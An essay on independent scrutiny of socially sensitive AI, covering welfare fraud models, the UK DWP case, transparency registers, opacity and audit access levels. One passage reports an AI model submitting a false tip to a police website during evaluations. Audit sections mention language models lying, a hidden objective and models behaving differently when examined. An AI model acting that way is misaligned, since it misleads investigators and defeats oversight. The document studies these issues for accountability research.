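# Independent scrutiny of socially sensitive AI systems: whether it can protect people from harm, and what prevents it

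## What meaningful scrutiny is and which AI systems need it

Independent scrutiny of AI is the examination of AI systems by people outside the organisations that build and use them. Courts, regulators, parliaments, ombudsmen, journalists, academics and paid auditors all do some of it, though their powers differ greatly. Much of their attention goes to systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a visit from the police. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that experts disagree about how serious the various threats from AI are, but nearly all want outsiders to examine consequential systems. It also notes that owners have been reluctant to give researchers access because they are concerned about their users' privacy, the security of their systems and the value of their intellectual property. Even when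 outsiders get access and find a serious fault, their findings may not lead to any change.

A hypothetical city pays welfare benefits to 10,000 people. It buys a model from a software company to score every claimant's risk of fraud. The city refers the claimants with the highest scores to its fraud team, who can demand bank statements and suspend payments while they investigate. The company is the developer, the organisation that builds an AI system, and the city is the deployer, the organisation that uses it on people.

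Some of the high scorers will have done nothing wrong. The usual measure of this mistake is the false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system flags. If 9,800 of the claimants are honest and the model flags 490 of them for investigation, the rate is 5 per cent. Even at that rate, which may look tolerable, 490 honest people are under investigation, some of them without money for the rent, and they need someone to find out why they were flagged and correct the mistake.

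### Which systems count as socially sensitive

The city's model is a socially sensitive AI system, meaning that its errors or biases can seriously affect people's income, liberty, health, work, family life or equal treatment. A hiring filter, which discards most job applications before a recruiter reads any, also fits this definition because it affects people's work and income, and their equal treatment if it ranks women below equally qualified men. The EU's AI Act has a similar category, "high-risk", which includes systems for hiring and promotion, social welfare, predictive policing and automated grading, as well as medical devices (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

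A companion chatbot, a program that people talk to as they would to a friend, is a less obvious case. It makes no decisions about people, so they have no score or refusal letter to appeal against. But a lonely user can come to depend on it, and a user in a crisis can get terrible advice from it, so its errors can seriously affect health. The definition therefore covers it, though a definition based on decisions would not. *Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) sorts harms into several classes. One is allocative harms, where a system distributes resources unfairly, and the welfare model and the hiring filter mostly belong there. Others include interpersonal harms, where a system damages relations between people, and quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some groups than for others.

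A film recommender is not socially sensitive, because a bad suggestion only wastes somebody's evening. Some of the literature treats recommenders as more serious. Deborah Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), lists music and video recommendations alongside loans and prison sentences as algorithmic decisions that powerfully affect lives. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposed questionnaire for people assessing an AI system, also singles out recommender systems and search engines, and has the assessor grade possible harms on a scale from "moderate or minor" to "catastrophic". But the concern there is whether people can take part in solving problems together, which applies more to news and politics than to comedies. Whether a recommender is socially sensitive depends on its use, since the same ranking technique can be harmless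 on a film site and sensitive on a news site.

The contested word in the definition is "seriously". *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) objects to classifying some risks as minimal, and gives the example of speech recognition that fails on certain accents or ways of talking. The people it fails on get frustrated, and some change how they speak just to use it. The paper calls this a serious harm and says the people who suffer it should take part in regulators' discussions. Under the definition used here, whether the harm is serious depends on the circumstances. A music speaker that mishears a regional accent is a nuisance. If the city's benefits office takes calls only through the same software, claimants with that accent lose access to their income, and the software is as sensitive as the fraud model. No formula will settle every such case, and people who have never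 been misheard are poorly placed to judge these cases alone.

### Accountability and the things people mistake for it

Scrutiny here means examination by someone entitled or able to question those responsible for a system. It is one part of accountability. The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union that is now often cited in writing on algorithms. It defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is the body the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

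If the city publishes a leaflet about its model, it has informed the general public, but it has not been held to account, because no particular forum has questioned it. Answering a journalist's questions voluntarily doesn't count either, because the city has no obligation to answer. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but are often good at getting people redress.

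The city would have to answer to several forums at once. Its council could question the responsible official, a court could review a suspended payment, an audit office could inspect the programme, and an association of claimants could demand a meeting. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, because each forum wants different information and judges by different standards. An audit office might commend the model for the money it recovers while a court finds it discriminatory.

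Johnson accepts most of this but thinks it describes only practices that already exist. Suppose a citizens' group asks a manufacturer which chemicals it releases into the local water, and the manufacturer replies that it has no legal duty to say. On a strict reading of Bovens, there is no accountability here, which seems wrong to Johnson. Demands for an explanation, even unsuccessful ones, can help to establish the expectation that somebody owes one. She sees algorithmic accountability as still at that stage, "in the making". This is a fair point about how norms develop, but it would do little for a claimant whose payment the city has stopped this month. Her argument about who the actor is is stronger. An algorithm has no obligations and cannot answer questions or face consequences, so the people who design it and the people who use it have to.

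Her main complaint is that public debate focuses on the opacity of algorithms and so treats transparency as the cure. A system is opaque to a person who cannot, for whatever reason, know or understand how it works. Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Bovens regards transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any forum examining it. For example, the city could post all of the model's code online without anyone reading it.

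Explainability is narrower. It means that people can understand how the system reached its output. Johnson observes that it remains unclear what makes an explanation adequate, and for whom. Even an excellent explanation may be of little use. For example, a claimant could fully understand that her score was high because she had moved house three times in two years, but have nobody to complain to.

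An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system against stated claims, expectations or standards. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built the system nor works under contract for those who built or use it. People most often confuse audits with accountability because audits come closest to it. Nick Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, distinguishes the two because an audit only produces information, which forums must then understand and act on. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit systems in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms. A weak or narrow audit can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable, a practice known as audit washing.

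Auditability, finally, is a property of both the system and the organisation around it. Verma and colleagues define it as the capacity for independent assessment against set standards, and stress that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. An auditor can learn a lot from good logs and documented data, even when no one fully understands the model.

### Why nobody answers for the harm

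In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum worried that computers were eroding accountability. She described four barriers to it: the problem of many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. By then, patients had died or been injured at several clinics that used the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, still uses her four barriers to discuss the case. Nissenbaum started from an older idea of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it through some fault of her own. An accountable person comes forward and answers for the harm. Each barrier gives people a reason or an excuse not to do so.

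Nissenbaum revisited the barriers to accountability with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which concludes that machine learning has, on the whole, raised them.

Many hands was a problem in 1996 because teams wrote software in modules and combined it with other firms' code and hardware. In machine learning, one group frames the problem and picks the data, another chooses a type of model and trains it many times, somebody selects the "best" version by some metric, and another group monitors it in use. Often the model also contains a large general-purpose component that many people at a different company helped to train. In the welfare case, somebody decided that the records of past investigations were a fair guide to who commits fraud, and a claimant can't tell whether it was the city's data office or the company. Cooper and colleagues think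 that tracing such decisions is a hard but feasible technical challenge. Bovens adds a practical shortcut, which is to treat the organisation as the actor. A court can then hold the city liable without first establishing which analyst did what.

Programmers called errors "bugs" and presented them as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible. A model that learns from examples will always misclassify some cases, and engineers suspect that one scoring 100 per cent has memorised its training data, so a wrong result looks like a normal feature of the method. Cooper and colleagues reply that many harmful errors come from choices people made earlier, including the choice to sort people into separate classes. The city's model may classify every claimant as either honest or fraudulent, when many have simply filled in a confusing form wrongly.

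Nissenbaum compares blaming the computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is part of the cause, but it intended nothing. The modern version of this excuse relies more on numbers. Suppose the company guaranteed the city a false positive rate of no more than 5 per cent. All 490 investigations of honest people are then within specification, and the company can say that the model performs as promised. Cooper and colleagues object that people set the margin, and that meeting it overall does not account for the harm to any one person. They cite Northpointe, which made a risk-assessment tool that American courts used. Faced with evidence of racial bias, the firm replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and pointed to a measure on which no bias appeared. Cooper and colleagues also note that developers can switch between excuses. If nobody accepts that an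 individual error is within the expected margin, a developer can call it a bug, and if nobody accepts that, the developer can cite the margin again.

Ownership without liability is the most straightforward of the four. Software companies claimed strong property rights in their products but used their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products did. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers now also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and that some manufacturers blame the human user, as happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot.

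None of this is inevitable. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory models as an unavoidable result of biased data, but instead built a research field around correcting them. This is good evidence that expectations can change among researchers, but weaker evidence that they can change among city governments and their suppliers, who answer to other people and have budgets to defend.

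### Six conditions

What would it take for scrutiny to help the 490? The case that it can protect people rests on six conditions, and scrutiny is meaningful, in the sense used from here on, when it meets all of them:

1. Notice: people outside know that the system is in use.
2. Understanding: someone can work out what the system does and why.
3. Access: the examiner gets to see enough of the system and its records.
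4. Independence: the examiner does not depend on the developer or the deployer.
5. Consequence: the findings lead to a change in the system or a penalty for those responsible.
6. Remedy: the people the system has harmed get the decision corrected and the loss made good.

Part of this list comes from Bovens's definition. A forum needs access and understanding to question an actor properly, and consequences are the last element of his definition. Independence, remedy and notice go beyond it. His forum can be the actor's own superior, so it need not be independent. Nor does his definition require remedy, since a court could satisfy it completely by fining the city heavily while the claimant was still short of three months' payments. Notice hardly comes up in his article because people generally know that a European agency exists, but they may well not know about a scoring model. *AI-deploying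 organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* points out that the people AI affects most may be the least aware that anybody is using it to make decisions about them.

Enthusiasts for audits tend to overlook the fifth condition. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) strongly favours outside scrutiny of large language models, but concedes that scrutiny has an impact only to the extent that it changes important decisions. It also warns that people may trust the results too much and feel safer than they are.

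If all six conditions are necessary, the argument is fragile in a way that is easy to underestimate. Give each condition a chance of 0.8, assuming that the ones before it on the list already hold. The figure is invented, and for most real systems it is probably generous. The chance that all six hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about one in four. Reformers who concentrate on a single condition gain less than they might hope. Perfect access, with everything else unchanged, raises the total only from 26 to 33 per cent. One very weak condition is enough to ruin the rest: if the chance of a remedy is 0.2, the total drops below 7 per cent. To bring the whole chain up to 80 per cent, each condition would need a chance of about 0.96.

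The multiplication is valid even if the conditions are related, because each 0.8 already takes the earlier conditions as given. But it would be wrong to use figures from surveys that measured each condition separately. Suppose such surveys found that each condition held in 80 per cent of cities. All six together could then hold in anywhere from none of the cities, if the failures were spread widely enough, to 80 per cent, if the same cities failed every condition. The true share is plausibly nearer 80 per cent than zero, since a city that tells claimants about its model is also more likely to open it to an auditor.

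### Can one condition stand in for another?

Scrutiny is arguably much less orderly in practice than this, because when one route closes, people find another. If an employee of the software company leaks the scoring rules to a newspaper, outside researchers can see what the contract had kept from them. Bovens describes a more respectable indirect route, in which ombudsmen and audit chambers usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. The law can also make a condition less important. Under strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues recommend for harms to which many people contributed, a victim gets compensation without proving fault. A claimant could then win her money back even if no expert had worked out why the model flagged her.

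Allowing for this objection raises the estimate considerably. If something else compensates in half of the cases where a condition fails, the chance for each condition rises from 80 to 90 per cent and the overall chance rises from 26 to 53 per cent, which is still only about even.

Substitutes also leave more gaps than the arithmetic implies. A leak depends on someone willing to risk their job, and it reveals only one version of a model, which the company may later retrain. Strict liability does not help claimants who do not know a model was involved, or whose harm the courts do not recognise. Notice is especially hard to replace. People seldom look for a way around a system they have never heard of, so someone else has to discover it for them.

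The first five conditions are enough to protect people the system has not yet reached. If the city scraps the model because of an audit, next year's claimants are safe from it even if nobody compensates the 490. People the system has already flagged also need the sixth condition, remedy, because a leaked document or a critical report does not cover their rent arrears.

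## Finding out that an AI system is in use

A claimant in the hypothetical city may never learn that a model selected her claim for review. The letter telling her about the review could be the same as one sent because a neighbour had reported her. Until she, her lawyer or her councillor finds out that the city scores claimants, none of them can ask whether the scoring is fair.

They might find out from the city, which could list the model in a public register or mention it in the letter. A journalist could make a freedom of information request, which obliges a public body to hand over records unless a legal exemption applies, or could find the software company's contract in the city's procurement records. An employee could leak the story, or the company could announce the sale, perhaps as advertising. Outsiders can start only the information request and the contract search, and both work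 best for people who already suspect that a model is in use.

### Registers and notices

In the UK, public bodies describe their algorithmic tools on a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and publish the records on the government's website. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for all departments on 6 February 2024. The 2024 mandate did not cover city councils, but the government said it intended to extend the duty to the wider public sector over time. The science and technology department, DSIT, runs the scheme. Its *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives two examples of tools that could be in scope: a machine-learning score that helps a department decide who is eligible for benefits, and a council chatbot that answers residents' questions.

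The register was almost empty for years. The UK government's *Working in the open* puts it at over 70 records in May 2025. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports 125 records by April 2026, of which only nine dated from before 2025. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) counts at least 55 automated systems that the UK government had used, based on a list that the legal charity Public Law Project had compiled by 2024. That is about six times the number of pre-2025 records still on the register in April 2026.

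The official register is now longer than the charity's, but neither shows what share of socially sensitive systems has been made public, because no outsider knows how many such systems departments use. The charity could list only the systems it had managed to discover, and the official register includes a Treasury tool for sorting correspondence, which is unlikely to cause anyone serious harm.

Outsiders can also do little about a missing or incomplete record in the register. The duty to publish comes from government guidance and is not legally binding. Departments may withhold details on the same grounds as under the Freedom of Information Act, but someone who thinks a department has misused the Act can complain, and the ruling on that complaint can be enforced. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the register has no equivalent complaints process, which leaves departments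 at risk of "marking their own homework".

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply most of the high-risk systems on its list, including those for hiring, credit scoring and welfare, to register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems, but private firms need not, so a job applicant could look up a hiring filter without learning which employers use it. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control systems go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. An asylum seeker's lawyer therefore could not look up a system for assessing asylum claims. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

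Registers mostly help people who read them regularly, such as journalists and campaigners. A notice reaches the person affected, and the Act will also require organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. How much this helps will depend on what the notice says and where it appears. A line deep in a privacy policy saying "We may use automated tools" is unlikely to prompt a claimant to ask why her payment has stopped.

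### Why Parliament and the courts see so little

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that the institutions that normally examine government in the UK mostly can't see its AI systems, from before a system goes into use until long afterwards. They call this the "deficient scrutiny problem". It would make registers more important.

The difficulty begins when government designs or buys the software. Programmers have to turn law and policy into code, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards find little sign that anyone checks the result against data protection, equality and human rights law. Outsiders did not know who had developed at least 29 of the systems on the charity's list, so they could not question the developers. Contracts can also stay hidden. In March 2020 the National Health Service hired Palantir, an American data company, to help build a store of Covid-19 data. The £1 contract went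 through a fast-track route for minor purchases, with no published tender. It became public only after privacy activists asked questions, and the extension cost £23.5 million.

Next, a change to a statute needs parliamentary approval, but code that determines whom officials will investigate does not, even if it affects as many people. Finally, if somebody brings a case after the system is in use, judges may defer to the government's account without examining the software or its data. A claimant who wins may get her own decision overturned while the system remains in use. On this argument, the overall harm is "ignorance about harm", because nobody can say whether the government is breaking the law.

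The point about Parliament is the weakest part. Parliament doesn't approve staff manuals or caseworkers' rules of thumb either, and those also determine who gets investigated. Code is different because most people could not read it even if they had it, whereas anyone can look up a statute and the debates that led to it, and a leaked manual is in English.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose making government assess the impact of every such system before using or buying it. They also propose adding algorithmic audits to the duty of candour, which requires a public body to be open with the court when someone challenges its decisions. Such an audit could help a judge a great deal, but only once someone brings a case, and a person who has never heard of the system is unlikely to do so. Impact assessments come early enough to help, provided that someone outside government can read them.

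### The Department for Work and Pensions

The history of one British fraud model shows how long it can take to find out that an AI system is in use. Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants who can't wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the online service for advances was vulnerable to fraud. It put suspected fraud over about 18 months at 100,000 claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

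The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced several controls, including a machine-learning model it began using in 2021. According to DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model is trained on the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. An official then reviews the riskiest requests and approves or declines each one.

Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* recounts that in July 2022 campaigners found the model in the department's annual accounts and an audit office report. This appears to have been the first confirmation outsiders got. The department said it had assessed the trials for their effect on equality. But in an answer preserved in *Universal Credit*, a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records, it refused to publish the trial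 results, saying that fraudsters could use them. In a later answer on the same site, a minister said that screening for bias had found no areas of concern.

Documents that the department released under freedom of information law at the end of 2024 contradicted this. The department admitted in them that it had found bias in the model, according to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had been pressing the department on the subject since at least 2023, when the department's top official discussed in a letter, *TM26* (Schofield, 2023), what it might publish about protected groups. The committee later concluded, partly on campaigners' evidence, that the department still hadn't done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*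 reports that the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias. A full fairness assessment came out in July 2025.

Trendall reports that, according to the assessment, the model was more likely to flag claimants aged 35 and over, although officials were less likely to find anything wrong with their requests. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials rejected the same share of flagged requests in both groups. Even when that share is equal, one group can face more unwarranted suspicion. Suppose the model flags 20 in every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 40 in every 1,000 from non-UK nationals, and officials reject a quarter of the flagged requests in each group. The flags are equally accurate, but 15 sound requests per 1,000 from UK nationals come under suspicion, compared with 30 per 1,000 from non-UK nationals. Age was the only legally protected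 characteristic for which the department had fully measured the risk of discrimination.

The model appeared in the official register in December 2025, more than four years after the department began using it. Citing crime prevention, the department left 17 fields blank, including the model's name and the number of requests it flags. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how many honest people the model delays.

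Figures from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) allow a rough estimate of how many flagged requests for advances are sound. In 2024–25 the department paid out £0.8 billion in advances and estimated fraud and error at between zero and £60 million, or at most 7.5 per cent. DWP says its model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. If so, perhaps 22 per cent of flagged requests at most involve fraud or error, and over three-quarters are sound. This estimate could be well off, because it mixes sums of money with numbers of requests. The harm to each person is usually small, since the median delay for flagged requests that officials go on to approve is one extra day.

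These claimants are unlikely to know why they waited. When an MP asked in January 2025 whether the department had told claimants that machine learning flags cases, the minister referred to a general "Personal Information Charter", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). The official on the case, the one person a claimant might speak to, wouldn't know either, because the department doesn't tell reviewers which requests the model flagged. It has a good reason for this, since knowing the score could bias them.

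Targeted Case Reviews, a much larger programme, have been even harder to find out about. They check existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes and fraud, and staff had reviewed over a million claims by March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). In 2024 a minister was asked whether AI helped to select these cases and replied that the department used "advanced analytics" (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2024). Welfare advisers discussed a freedom of information reply in an online thread, *‘There will always be a human intervention’*. They found that the department had blacked out a whole part of one impact assessment and, in the same part of another, everything except the words they used as the thread's title.

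Public Law Project (2024) had to piece together a legal letter on behalf of another charity, the Work Rights Centre, from public reports, a parliamentary debate, ministers' answers and information requests. Its description of the system often hedges with phrases like "it appears".

In October 2026 an MP asked how many benefit claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and said that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all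 the decisions.

Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation and the model's output goes through a member of staff before any referral. But an MP who read only the October answer could easily have concluded there was nothing to ask about. It is also debatable whether the test belongs in the register yet. The UK government has said that departments will publish records once tools are live or "being piloted publicly", and a department could say that a test it has barely announced is not a public pilot.

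The case supports Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards on timing, since the public learned of the model only after the department had begun to use it. But it counts against their pessimistic view of Parliament. Auditors and a persistent committee, using evidence from campaigners, got a reluctant department to publish a good deal of information. In early 2026 the committee also learned that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. Few systems will get that much attention, though, and councils have no equivalent of the Public Accounts Committee to examine their fraud models.

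### When only the company knows

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic reported it in October as one of the unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip ended up as spam, but a believable one might have sent detectives after the wrong person. The company took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

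None of the public routes would have uncovered this. The police hadn't bought the model, so there was no contract to find, and freedom of information law doesn't give residents access to a private company's test logs. The police had the tip, but presumably couldn't tell where it came from. Everyone depended on Anthropic to notice what had happened and admit it, and it did both late. Outsiders don't know how many similar incidents other companies have missed or kept quiet about, and a company that reports all its incidents may look less safe than one that reports none.

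### Does disclosure help people cheat?

Governments have a serious reason for secrecy, since people who know how a system works can get round it. The DWP's top official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters, as The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* reports. If the hypothetical city announced that three house moves in two years raise a claimant's score, fraudsters would stop reporting their moves. Some honest people might stop too, and the city's records would become less accurate.

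Fraudsters could exploit knowledge of a system's rules, which is a good reason to keep confidential the facts it looks at, the weight it gives them and the score that triggers an investigation. It is a poor reason to hide the system's existence, because anyone planning to defraud a benefits office already assumes that it runs checks, and learning that one of them uses machine learning doesn't tell them how to avoid detection. The DWP's model has been public knowledge since 2022. The department estimated fraud in advances at between £20 million and £85 million for 2021–22, and between nothing and £60 million for 2024–25. These figures don't prove that disclosure was harmless, because the ranges overlap and other controls do most of the fraud prevention, but they give no sign that many people exploited the news.

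Results by group are also fairly safe to publish, because a fraudster can't do much with the fact that the model wrongly flags too many people over 35. The department once refused to release any trial results, but it now publishes its fairness findings and a headline figure for the model's performance. It could still argue that criminals piece small details together, which is plausible for the sources of its data but much less so for the model's name.

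Disclosure is hardest to justify in police work, because suspects who learn that a surveillance tool exists may change their behaviour. That could justify listing some tools in the closed part of the EU's register, but that part also covers migration and asylum. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards describe a British tool that selects immigration cases for officers to act on. Documents released under freedom of information law show that it filters people by nationality, age and at least one other protected characteristic, which the government has blacked out. People can't change their age to affect how the tool filters them, and most other protected characteristics, such as race and disability, are no easier to change.

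## Technical opacity and what testing from outside can show

Suppose the hypothetical city has admitted that it uses a fraud model, and a claimant under investigation asks a welfare adviser to find out why she got a high score. The adviser could fail because the city refuses to say, because it sends a file that neither of them can read, or because its own staff don't know. People would call the model opaque in all three cases, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

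### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. Even someone who has the code and can read it may be unable to follow how hundreds of weak signals combine into one claimant's score.

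Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a system's size alone can keep a competent reader from understanding it. She may understand each step but never get through all the connections, and if the company retrains the model every few weeks, her findings will be out of date before she finishes. Wood and Rebera call this opacity in practice. They use opacity in principle for systems that nobody could understand however long they had. They think almost all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, but they exempt some small models, and a city's fraud model could well be one of those.

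In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Under shallow opacity, the person affected doesn't know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts don't know either. Under deep opacity, nobody can know, even with perfect expertise. Müller's example is the information in a dataset, because no one can foresee what future methods or combination with other data might reveal. The city therefore could not honestly promise claimants that their records will never reveal a pregnancy or a political opinion.

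Müller's shallow opacity covers what Burrell calls deliberate secrecy and much of what she calls technical illiteracy, because in both cases somebody at the city or the company could supply the reasons. His standard opacity is close to the kind she attributes to machine learning itself, and she has no equivalent for deep opacity. Müller's categories help identify whom to ask, but Burrell's are better for choosing a remedy, because a refusal to answer needs a different remedy from an answer that can't be understood. The table adds deep opacity to Burrell's three forms and applies some common remedies to the welfare model.

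| Remedy | Deliberate secrecy | Technical illiteracy | Complexity of the model | Deep opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the code and scoring rules | Removes it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Pay an expert to advise claimants | No effect | Removes most of it | Helps a little | No effect |
| Replace the model with a ten-item scorecard | No effect | Helps | Removes it | No effect |
| Test the model on thousands of invented claims | Helps | No effect | Helps | No effect |
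| Collect less data about claimants | No effect | No effect | Helps a little | Helps |

Claimants cannot check a scorecard that the city keeps secret, even if it is simple enough to add up on paper. American courts had a similar problem with COMPAS, Northpointe's risk-assessment tool. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes COMPAS as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could have assessed if not for trade secrecy, and that predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers do. Of the six kinds of opacity Rost lists, trade secrecy is the only one that disclosure alone would fully remove.

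### What each level of access reveals

When examiners can't understand a model just by reading it, they have to investigate it, and their findings depend on how much access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares several levels of access.

An examiner with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs. To test the welfare model, she would invent claims and record their scores. She could start with pairs of claims that differ in a single detail, such as the number of children. If the model always gives the same claim the same score, one pair is enough to show how changing that detail affects that claim's score. She could then run thousands of claims and compare the scores of different groups. She could also look for failures by leaving fields blank or entering foreign addresses.

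Casper and colleagues stress the limits of testing from outside. The examiner can try only a small fraction of the possible claims, so her results depend on which ones she thinks of. A bad result proves that a fault exists, but without further assumptions no number of good results can prove that there is none. She also can't study the parts of the system separately. If the city removes pensioners from the list after the model has scored them, she sees only the combined effect of the scoring and the removal. And a company that knows her test cases can correct the outputs for those cases and leave the fault in place.

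Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability behind a yes-or-no answer. White-box access gives the examiner the whole model, including its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. In a neural network, she can calculate how much a small change in each input would move the score, without trying the changes one by one. She can also check whether the model contains information that isn't on the claim form, such as nationality. If she can predict claimants' nationality from the model's internal values, those values contain that information and the model may be using it. If she can't, that is more reassuring than good results from black-box tests. Examiners with white-box access can also train a model further to see whether harmful abilities resurface, which matters more for a companion chatbot than for a fraud score.

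Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, documentation, internal tests and deployment records. The examiner could learn who decided which past claims counted as fraudulent, which districts investigators had concentrated on, and whether the company's own tests had found a problem that it did not fix. White-box access includes none of this, so an examiner could see every parameter of the welfare model without learning that its training data came from a single campaign against one group of claimants.

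Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue in *Auditing AI* that black-box access is more than enough in many cases, and compare it to crash-testing a car. They point out that training data can't show whether a hiring system discriminates, because developers can build both fair and unfair systems from the same data. Only the trained model shows how the system behaves. They concede that a person contesting a decision may also want to trace the choices that led to it. Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two groups have different aims. Cen and colleagues mainly want to know whether a system meets a criterion chosen in advance, and black-box testing suits that purpose. Casper and colleagues also want to find faults that nobody has thought to test for, and to learn what caused them.

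Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's size, how much of the audited model it could see, and how many queries it could make. For one task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, and the auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smaller auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of seeing the internals makes sense, because the gap can be calculated from the outputs, which the auditors could already see.

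Access mattered much more in another task, where the developer sometimes cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditors had to spot the substitution. Auditors that saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the internals raised their score by about 0.19 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Goyal and colleagues reason that a developer can easily fake an answer but would struggle to fake all the internal values that should lead to it. The classifiers took only five inputs, and the researchers designed the substitutions to be hard to detect, so the exact figures may not apply to a real fraud model.

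They also had auditors detect lies by four large language models. Auditors that saw one internal layer and trained on 100 replies slightly outperformed auditors that trained on 3,000 replies without seeing any internal layers. But even the auditors with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on the same scale when tested on kinds of lies they had not trained on. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a language model's parameters and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not. Rost adds that the most advanced models may behave differently when examined, a problem that even full access to their parameters may not solve.

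For the welfare model, this suggests that an examiner should first ask for plenty of data if she wants to know whether it flags one group more often. She needs access to the model's internals if she doubts that the company's answers are genuine, and to the records about the model if she wants to know why the groups are flagged at different rates.

### How many people a test needs

Outsiders often have no access to the model and have to rely on people who volunteer their own records. Suppose the city's 10,000 welfare claimants are split equally between two groups, and the welfare model flags 6 per cent of one group (300 people) and 4 per cent of the other (200 people). A claimants' association could detect this gap only if enough claimants volunteered their records.

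The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.06 and 0.04. The value of z₁ limits false alarms. At the conventional 5 per cent level, a test reports a gap that doesn't exist one time in twenty, and z₁ is 1.96. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist. For 80 per cent power it is 0.84. So

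n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,860.

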